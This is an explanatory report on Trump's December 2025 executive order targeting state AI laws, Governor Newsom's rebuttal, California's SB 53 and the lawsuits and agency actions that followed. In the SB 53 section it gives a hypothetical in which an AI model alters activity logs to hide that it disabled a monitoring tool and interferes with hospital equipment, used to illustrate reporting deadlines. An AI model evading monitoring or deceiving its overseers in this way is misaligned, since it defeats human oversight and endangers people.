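# Gavin Newsom's condemnation of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws

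## What did Trump's order direct the federal government to do about state AI laws?

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). Congress had set no general standard for AI, so states had been passing their own laws. According to a Stanford count cited in The Markup's *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation*, California had passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state. Its Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, attacked the order the same day in a press release, *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (California Governor's Office, 2025). The laws he was defending included SB 53, which imposes disclosure and safety-reporting duties on developers of the most capable AI models and was due to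 take effect in January 2026.

The December 2025 order directs federal officials to sue states, list the state laws the administration objects to, withhold some grant money, look for federal rules that might displace state ones, and draft a bill for Congress. It does not itself repeal or suspend any state law. Trump had to act indirectly for constitutional reasons.

### Why a president cannot cancel a state law

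An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the people who run federal departments and agencies. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a primer for Congress's nonpartisan research service, explains that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. An order has legal force only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated. Trump can instruct the Attorney General and the Secretary of Commerce, who work for him, but not governors or state legislators. A later president can revoke the order, and courts can set aside agency actions under it that violate a statute or the Constitution.

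Federal law, however, can override state law. This is called preemption, and it comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) sets out its forms. Congress can state in a statute that it displaces state rules. If Congress doesn't, a court can still infer displacement when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves states no room, or when a state law conflicts with federal law. The two conflict when a company cannot obey both, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In all these cases courts look to the purpose of Congress, and a president's policy preference is not enough to preempt state law. A federal agency's regulation can also preempt state law, but generally only where Congress has given the agency the authority, as Bullock (2025) points out in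 *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI on a leaked draft of the order.

The order also relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has interpreted that power as limiting state laws even where Congress has not legislated. A state may not favor its own businesses over outsiders. Courts can also strike down a law that treats everyone alike if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits, a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*. But effects in other states do not by themselves make a law invalid. In 2023 the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although California imports most of its pork. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court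 Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023), all nine justices rejected a near-automatic rule against state laws that control conduct elsewhere, but they disagreed about how the *Pike* balancing test should work.

The order's critics and supporters agree that it does not itself override state laws. Pfefferkorn (2025), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, called the order "very bad" and noted that executive orders cannot require or forbid states to do anything. The supportive essay *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, whose author had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, stated in capital letters that the order creates no new preemption.

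### Two failures in Congress

The White House first tried to block state AI laws through Congress, which could have done so directly. In the spring of 2025, Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of Trump's tax bill. The Senate version tied the ban to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund for high-speed internet. People disagreed about how much of that money was at risk. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said the language held $42 billion hostage. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a page on her site, records her campaign against the measure. Bullock read the final drafts as putting BEAD money at risk only for states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new funds.

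Opponents came from both parties and included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise collapsed during the all-night voting session, and Blackburn joined the effort to remove the provision. The Senate removed it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

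In November David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. A draft of the executive order leaked during that effort. By early December the effort had failed too, and Scalise told reporters the bill had not been the "best place" for preemption, according to Axios in *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). On December 8 Trump announced on social media that he would sign a "ONE RULE" order that week, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Says He’ll Sign Executive Order Curbing State AI Rules* (2025).

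### The order, section by section

Section 2 of Trump's order makes it national policy to sustain American AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". Federal officials are to measure state laws against that standard, which is political rather than legal, so a state law can conflict with it and still be lawful.

| Section | Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
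| 3 | Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | Deny some BEAD money to states with listed laws | March 11, 2026 |
| 5(b) | All agencies | Review whether other grants can carry such conditions | None |
| 6 | Chairman, Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list |
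| 7 | Chairman, Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on "truthful outputs" | March 11, 2026 |
| 8 | White House AI and science advisers | Draft a preemption bill for Congress | None |

The AI Litigation Task Force, a unit of the Justice Department, exists solely to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the policy. Trump suggested three grounds: that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. The department could already bring such suits, and *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws* acknowledges that the Task Force still has to persuade a court that each law was illegal all along. The unit's mere existence could discourage legislatures, which the essay calls "the point," because lawsuits cost a state money even when it wins.

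Much of the rest of the order depends on the Commerce Department's list of state laws. The list must at least include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs, and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The Secretary may also name state laws that promote innovation. Until the list appears, the BEAD condition applies to no state laws, and the countdown to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) deadline does not begin.

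The only state law Trump named in the order is Colorado's 2024 statute banning "algorithmic discrimination". He argued that it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The November draft also attacked California's SB 53 as a burdensome disclosure regime, but the White House removed that paragraph before the signing, as Broadband Breakfast noted in *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* (2025). The deletion did little to protect SB 53, since Sections 4 and 6 still target compelled disclosure.

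Section 6 tells the FCC chairman to begin considering a national standard for what companies must report and disclose about their AI models, which would override conflicting state rules. The order doesn't require him to adopt one, and *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws*, though it supports the order, raises questions about whether the FCC has the authority. Section 7 tells the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, to issue a policy statement explaining when that ban overrides state AI laws. The theory is that it does so when a state requires a company to make its model produce false statements. A policy statement on its own generally cannot preempt state law, Bullock notes, though companies and federal lawyers could cite it in court.

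Section 8 calls for a draft federal law that would preempt the state laws Trump objects to. The draft may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. Section 8 also allows exemptions for "other topics" to be decided later.

These exemptions are narrower than they sounded at the signing, because they limit only the proposal to Congress. Sacks told the audience that the administration would not push back on children's safety laws, Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center objected that nothing in the exemptions restrains the lawsuits or the funding conditions, and it is right about the text. Pfefferkorn read the order more generously, as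 a signal to leave state laws against AI-generated child abuse material alone. Sacks's promise may have been sincere, but the exemptions do not guarantee it.

### How much of California's broadband money was exposed

The Markup reported that California had a potential $1.8 billion in broadband funding at stake, much of it already committed to projects that would connect more than 300,000 people. That is close to the state's whole BEAD allocation of about $1.86 billion, but the order's BEAD condition does not apply to most of it. Section 5(a) covers only "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid for the connections. States had hoped to spend that money on uses such as workforce training and helping people get online.

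Nationally, about $21 billion was left over, half the program. California had less left over because it planned to spend a larger share on construction than almost any other state, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Announces Grant Winners With BEAD Final Proposal* (2025). According to the California Public Utilities Commission's draft *Resolution T-17920* (2026), the plan that California submitted in December 2025 devoted about $1.576 billion to deployment, which left somewhat under $300 million, and the version that federal officials approved on July 17, 2026 devoted $1.415 billion, which left about $450 million. The order could therefore reach roughly 15 percent of California's allocation under the submitted plan and 24 percent under the approved one, before administrative costs. The share grew because federal reviewers had pressed the state to cut costs and drop locations.

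California was not assured of this money even before the order. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, had withdrawn approval for non-deployment spending in June 2025. As of September 2026, it still had not settled the rules for most of the leftover funds.

California was among the last states to get its deployment plan approved. Randall's *Illinois and California both remain in a state of BEAD limbo* attributes the delay largely to the order, citing other publications. If so, the order held up money that its text does not restrict. The Commission gives more routine causes, describing eight rounds of federal queries about costs, matching funds and which locations qualified. Those queries do not rule out a political motive, but the delay is weak evidence that California stood to lose the full $1.8 billion.

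The larger unknown is Section 5(b), which requires every agency to consider attaching similar conditions to its discretionary grants. An agency could ask a state that already had an offending law to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted. Bullock put federal grants to state and local governments at about a trillion dollars a year, more than a quarter of it discretionary, and said it would take further research to determine how much was legitimately at risk. *Raising the Cost of Bad AI Laws* predicted that the provision would have little effect, since agencies dislike disrupting their own programs. Bullock thought the funding threats could do more to change state behavior than anything else in the draft, though less so in California, a rich state that can afford to forgo some federal money and whose politicians gain by fighting Trump.

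### The administration's case

At the signing, Trump argued that developers needed one "central source of approval" and could not be expected to get "50 different approvals from 50 different states". He acknowledged that this source might sometimes refuse. Sacks said the states were "running in 50 different directions". He cited more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, over 100 of them already passed and a quarter of them in Illinois, New York and California.

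Hendrix calls the thousand-bill claim disputed, and a bill binds nobody until it passes. "Approvals" is also a stronger word than the order supports. In Section 1, Trump made the more ordinary complaint that fifty regulatory regimes make compliance harder, "particularly for start-ups". This is the better version of the argument, because a small firm selling software nationwide has to work out what each state requires and has fewer lawyers than Google to do it.

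He also complained that some states regulate beyond their borders. The complaint has some merit in California's case, because a company that cannot afford to leave such a large market may follow California's rules everywhere. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a similar point about pork producers in the 2023 case, though the challenge to the California law failed.

Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also cited competition with China. Bessent told reporters at the signing, "It is pass/fail versus China," and said the United States had to keep its lead, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Trump said there would be only one winner, and in the same remarks said America was "winning by a lot". Neither man named a state law that had set the country back, and the worry was about what fifty legislatures might do next.

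The order did not create a single national law, though all of this is a respectable argument for one. Supporters of preemption commonly argue that rules should be uniform, while opponents want states to have room to experiment. If the Task Force won its cases before Congress acted, companies would face fewer state rules with no federal rule in their place. That is why Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that the order did nothing about the harms AI systems cause. Supporters answered that the order was a stopgap. Trump had left two advisers to draft the replacement but had set no deadline.

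## What did Newsom say, and which California laws was he defending?

In his December 11 release, Newsom claimed that the order serves to enrich Trump and his associates, that federal control of AI would mean no safeguards, and that California shows regulation and growth can coexist. He gave many figures to support the last claim but almost nothing to support the other two.

### The corruption charge

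Newsom accused Trump of "ongoing grift" and wrote that the president and his AI adviser "aren't making policy — they're running a con." He meant David Sacks, though the California Governor's Office printed the name as "Davis". Newsom did not cite any payment or investment, or name any company that stood to profit from the order.

He could have cited *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself*, a New York Times investigation published on November 30, 2025, which counted 708 technology investments in Sacks's financial disclosures. At least 449 were in companies with ties to AI that Sacks's policies could help, directly or indirectly.

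Federal law makes it a crime for officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, unless they get a waiver. The New York Times reported that the White House gave Sacks two waivers in 2025, saying his remaining holdings were "not so substantial". Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance, in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Members of Congress had already begun asking in September about his conflicts of interest and whether he had exceeded the 130-day limit on his temporary post, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025).

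Sacks denied all of it. He said he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments to take the job, at substantial cost, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflicts. He wrote in a statement, quoted in The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict*, that he had "debunked in detail" the newspaper's accusations. TheWrap reported that a White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said he had dealt with potential conflicts before he started. Fortune (2025) called it unlikely that Sacks, worth an estimated $2 billion, had gone to Washington mainly to grift, but expected him and his friends to benefit from the administration's policies.

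The reporting shows that Sacks had a serious conflict of interest, but not that he made money from his post, because his filings leave out the value of his remaining stakes and the dates of his sales. The connection to SB 53 is weaker still, because that law mainly affects a handful of very large developers, and Sacks had sold his holdings in two such developers, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Broader state laws, such as those on chatbots, could matter more to the startups in which he kept stakes.

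None of this is evidence that Trump enriched himself through the order, which is the first half of Newsom's charge. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman from California, came closer to offering some. In a statement the same day, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Blasts Trump’s Executive Order To Block State-Level AI Laws* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2025), she called the White House "pay-to-play" and noted that big technology companies had donated to Trump's ballroom project. The donations are a reason for suspicion, but they don't show that anyone traded them for the order. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had also lobbied for such a measure for months, and successful lobbying would explain the order even if there was no con.

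### Safeguards and growth

Newsom based his second claim on the record of Trump and congressional Republicans, who he said had shown themselves "incapable of passing even the most basic consumer protections" on AI. He cited no bill or vote. The failed 2025 moratorium gives him some support, since it would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

But "no AI safeguards" is an exaggeration. In May 2025, Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. General consumer protection law also applies to AI companies. Newsom could more accurately have said that no federal law imposed duties like those in SB 53.

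Newsom supported his third claim with figures. California was home to 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies. Of the US AI startup funding recorded on Carta, a platform that startups use to manage their shares, 51 percent went to the Bay Area and 11 percent to New York State between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025. California also had 15.7 percent of the country's AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8 percent for Texas.

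These figures show that California dominates the industry. They show little about the effect of its newest rules, because the funding data stop before Newsom signed SB 53, and the law was still three weeks from taking effect when he issued the release. They are evidence against the idea that any state regulation drives companies away, since the companies stayed while California passed 42 AI laws in a decade, according to KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* (2025).

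Newsom had also used nearly the same statistic to argue for caution. When he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill, in September 2024, he began his reasons by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) credited the state's lead to its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. Those are more plausible causes than California's AI laws, and they would have attracted companies even without those laws.

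### The laws on Newsom's list

The release ends with a list of the kinds of law that Newsom said the order threatened. He did not name SB 53 or any other statute, so the matches below are based on subject. One item is almost identical to the title of an earlier release, California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs bills to crack down on sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024). Mondaq's *California Governor Signs Bills To Reign In Deepfakes And AI Watermarking* describes the three bills involved. The item on performers fits two laws covered in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Newsom signs bills offering AI protections for actors* (2024). The child-safety item fits SB 243, which Tech Policy Press' *What Tech Bills California Governor Newsom Signed or Vetoed in 2025* (2025) calls the state's first attempt to regulate chatbots.

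| Item on the list | Likely statute | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding frontier AI development | SB 53 (2025) | Requires safety disclosures from developers of the largest models |
| Catastrophic harms | SB 53 (2025) | Requires reports of critical safety incidents |
| Child safety and self-harm | SB 243 (2025) | Requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as AI and operators to have a suicide-prevention protocol |
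| Sexually explicit deepfakes | SB 926 and SB 981 (2024) | Creates a crime and makes social media platforms take reports from victims |
| AI watermarking | SB 942 (2024) | Requires widely used AI generators to mark the origin of their content |
| Performers' digital likenesses | AB 2602 and AB 1836 (2024) | Restricts contracts for digital replicas and protects dead performers |
| AI-generated robocalls | AB 2905 (2024) | Requires automated calls to disclose an artificial voice |

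It was unclear how many of these laws the order put at risk. Josh Becker, the state senator who co-wrote SB 243, asked whether the order's exemption for child safety would cover it, since only some parts of the law protect children. Even for laws it covered, the exemption did not rule out lawsuits.

### What SB 53 requires

The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

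Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how they reduce that risk, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect unreleased models from theft. They must review the framework every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

Whenever a frontier developer releases a new model, it must also publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments. By default, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally.

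The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the act must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

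Developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Suppose a large developer discovers on March 2 that a model it uses for its own programming has been altering activity logs to hide that it switched off a monitoring tool. Nobody was testing it for such behavior. The company concludes that the episode shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, which makes it a critical safety incident. The company then has until March 17 to report the date, what happened in brief, why the incident qualifies and that it involved internal use. If the company also discovers on March 2 that the model is interfering with hospital equipment and patients could die, it must alert an authority by March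 3.

The company would not have to report that the model had deceived it if this happened only during a test designed to provoke deception. It would also not have to report the theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, unless the theft led to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the whistleblower monthly. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless.

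A large developer that misses a report, makes a materially misleading statement or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they also have reporting duties. The law does not require anyone to get approval before releasing a model, so Trump's complaint about "50 different approvals" does not apply to it.

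### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to submit safety plans to the Attorney General and be able to shut down their models, and would have exposed them to liability for harm (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). It would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

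In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a company was using its model in a high-risk setting. But he was open to state regulation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

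He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's Supreme Court. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection as near-term priorities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The newsletter called SB 53 a "weaker sequel" to the vetoed bill. In July, Wiener rewrote SB 53 to include the report's findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

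Legislators weakened it further to satisfy opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. A later law, SB 813, set up voluntary outside safety assessments, according to Sen. McNerney's office.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047, that it left out small models however dangerous, applies to SB 53 as well. The vetoed bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a $100 million cost test, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. SB 53's text acknowledges that more legislation may be needed for small models. The two differ mostly in how much they require of companies. Large developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and SB 53 made that compulsory. This may be the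 best support for Newsom's claim about growth, since a law that mostly requires what leading companies already do is unlikely to drive them out.

### Newsom's terms for a federal standard

Newsom defended SB 53 when he signed it, saying it struck a balance between protecting communities and letting the AI industry thrive (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). In the same announcement, his office presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

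In his letter to the state Senate, *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) wrote that if federal standards maintained or exceeded SB 53's protections, California should align its rules with them so that businesses would not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He asked legislators to do this while "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53."

Newsom was open to a national standard and shared Trump's concern about conflicting rules. They disagreed about how strict the standard should be and whether states should wait for it. Trump wanted a "minimally burdensome" standard and began by attacking state laws, while Newsom wanted to keep California's law until Congress passed one at least as strong.

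SB 53 already contains a limited version of this arrangement. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to SB 53's. A developer can then follow the federal standard instead, but failing to meet it would still violate California law. This option does not cover published frameworks. SB 53 also preempts city and county rules from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

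### DeSantis attacked the order's legal power

Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made a different argument in response to Trump's announcement. "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action," he posted three days before the signing (Michigan Public, 2025). He added that Congress could in theory do so, but said it had offered no coherent rules of its own and had only tried to stop states from acting for ten years. *Trump goes to war with states over AI* quotes a post in which he called this an "AI amnesty" (Northey and Clark, 2025).

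DeSantis's objection was that a president lacks the power to cancel state laws. Neither a sincere wish to help startups nor Sacks's investments would change whether a president has that power. Newsom's release contained no such legal argument. DeSantis was correct, but his point settled little about the order, because the order does not claim to cancel state laws.

After the signing, DeSantis, who was promoting his own AI bill, presented the order as almost friendly to his plans. He said the administration was encouraging states to do much of what the bill contained, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI Bill of Rights will move forward* (2025). As a Republican governor, he had good reason to keep the argument about the Constitution and avoid accusing Trump of corruption, while Newsom, a likely 2028 presidential candidate, did not. Even Steve Bannon, a former Trump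 strategist who had lobbied against Sacks's policies, said the adviser's judgment bothered him more than his conflicts of interest.

### Were Democratic governors too quiet?

Some on the left thought Newsom's party had done too little. In *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO*, Moore and Shaw (2025) reported for the investigative site Sludge that OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies had sent lobbyists to the Democratic Governors Association's meeting in Phoenix the weekend before the signing. Newsom attended, as did Mona Pasquil Rogers, Meta's policy director for California and a former Newsom adviser. Moore and Shaw wrote that Democratic governors had stayed "mostly silent" about the coming order, while Republicans such as DeSantis and Spencer Cox of Utah opposed it openly. More than 30 California-based organizations had signed a letter that month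 urging Newsom and other state leaders to take a public stand.

Truthout's *Why Are Dem Governors Staying Silent About Trump’s Attack* (2025) repeated the complaint but left out Newsom's statement, which Moore and Shaw had mentioned. Newsom had attacked the order within hours, in harsher language than DeSantis used. Other Democratic governors objected too. PYMNTS reported that a spokesperson for Illinois governor JB Pritzker called the order "unlawful" and that Wisconsin governor Tony Evers wrote to Trump to protest. The charge of silence is therefore wrong about the days after the signing, but it is stronger for the month before, when opposition from Democratic governors might have helped to change the order.

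There is less evidence that lobbyists bought this silence. An attendance list shows who was at the resort, but not what anyone discussed or whether a particular lobbyist spoke to Newsom. His closeness to the industry is easier to document from his public actions. He had vetoed SB 1047 and signed a less strict law that drew on input from companies such as OpenAI. In the same release where he called Trump's order corrupt, he advertised California's partnerships with Nvidia and with Google, which had lobbied for federal preemption.

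## Did the order lead to legal action against California, or by California?

The Justice Department took its first court action against a state AI law in April 2026, targeting Colorado. California was also in court over an AI law other than SB 53, but its opponent was Elon Musk's company xAI.

### Why California did not sue at once

The day after the signing, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said it was too early to decide on a lawsuit. "We don't sue until there's action that we can take," he said, according to KQED. His office had already sued the Trump administration 49 times that year. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, promised to go to court if the administration tried to enforce the order. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, reviewed the order's first six months in a June 22, 2026 commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation and mentioned no suit by any state against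 it.

States had good reason to wait. Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or is about to suffer one. Telling federal officials to draw up a list does not by itself injure California. The state would have a much stronger case once an agency refused it a grant because of an AI law. If the Justice Department sued California first, the state could make its arguments as the defendant.

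*Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (Bullock, 2025) outlines how a suit over BEAD money might go. A state would argue that Congress set a formula for dividing the money and never authorized the Commerce Department to withhold it over unrelated AI laws. It could also argue that the condition was coercive, which the Constitution's Spending Clause forbids. States won a similar case in November 2025, when a federal court in Rhode Island ruled that the Transportation Department could not make its grants depend on help with immigration enforcement.

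A suit over BEAD would be harder to win, because Congress exempted decisions about the program from the usual rules for challenging agencies. In suits brought under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn a decision only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States might avoid that limit by arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Bullock gave them "at least a decent chance" but noted that years of delay could deter some states even if they would eventually win.

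In the meantime, Bonta objected in writing. On December 18, 2025, he and 23 other attorneys general urged the FCC not to preempt state AI laws, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). They were responding to an inquiry the FCC had opened in September, before Trump signed the order. Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog, described the coalition as bipartisan and counted two such submissions. In July 2026, Bonta joined a similar comment to the FTC. Comments cannot stop an agency, but they put a state's objections on record before any lawsuit.

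Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of endangering the public. The suit, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), does not challenge the order.

### The federal deadlines

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before the Justice Department's deadline, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The law firm wrote, before the March deadlines, that the task force had not yet sued anyone, partly because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify laws for it first.

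Commerce did not publish its list on time. Some websites claim that the list came out on March 11 and named SB 53. But it was still missing on April 29, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a client alert from the law firm Jenner & Block. Jung found that both the list and the notice on BEAD funding were still missing on June 22.

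| Task | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force | January 10, 2026 | Met on January 9 |
| Commerce list of "onerous" state laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed; still missing on June 22 |
| Commerce notice on BEAD funding | March 11, 2026 | Missed; still missing on June 22 |
| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Missed; proposal issued on July 1 |
| FCC proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Countdown had not begun by June 22 |

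The missing list mattered more to California than the other delays because the BEAD funding condition and the FCC's deadline both depended on it. The threat of losing funding could still influence legislators, but as of June the administration had not formally named SB 53 as a law that could lead to that loss.

The FTC said in April that its statement would come "very soon". It published a proposal on July 1, almost four months late, and took comments until July 31. The commissioners voted 2 to 0 to publish the proposal.

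The FTC argues that people expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers, because companies market it that way. A company that secretly steers its system toward another goal deceives them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. A state law that pushes companies to do this would conflict with the federal ban on deception. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

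But the proposal also lets companies reduce their liability by prominently telling users what they have done, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). This weakens the case for preemption, because if disclosure cures the deception, a company can obey both laws by adjusting its model as the state requires and telling its users.

Bonta and 20 other attorneys general objected to the proposal on broader grounds in a comment submitted by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026). They argued that only Congress and the courts can decide that federal law preempts a state law, and they quoted the FTC's concession that the FTC Act "does not expressly preempt state law". They also argued that models have no neutral output for states to distort, since developers already shape what their models produce, for example by blocking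 help with weapons of mass destruction. The attorneys general have a stake in this because they enforce the laws that the FTC wants to displace, but they are right that a policy statement cannot settle whether federal law preempts those laws.

### xAI v. Colorado

Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026, but on April 9, xAI asked a federal court in Colorado to block it. According to Cooper and colleagues, xAI's complaint claimed that the law violated the First Amendment, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague to follow, and denied equal protection of the laws.

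On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case. This was the first time it had intervened in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Both of the department's arguments were based on equal protection.

The first argument concerned "disparate impact", which means that a practice treats everyone alike on its face but leaves some group worse off. Colorado could hold companies liable for such effects. The department argued that companies would have to adjust their models' outputs by race, sex or religion to avoid liability, and that this is itself discrimination. The second concerned an exemption for AI systems used solely to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department said this allowed companies to discriminate on purpose.

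Trump had suggested interstate commerce and existing federal regulations as grounds for these suits, but the department used neither. One possible reason is that a 1964 civil rights statute lets the Attorney General join private equal protection cases about race, religion, sex or national origin. That statute would be little help against SB 53, which does not concern discrimination.

The Task Force's role in the case is also unclear. Jung credits it with the intervention, but Cooper and colleagues noticed that the department's press statement did not mention the Task Force. When Axios asked whether the filing was part of the Task Force's work, the department did not immediately answer. Either way, the target fits the order, since Colorado's law was the only state law that Trump named in it.

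The same day, Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court had ruled on a request for a preliminary injunction, an order that suspends a law while a case continues. xAI would not file that request until Weiser had finished writing rules under the law. Three days later the court blocked enforcement entirely, according to Jung's WLF commentary. On May 14 Colorado enacted a narrower replacement.

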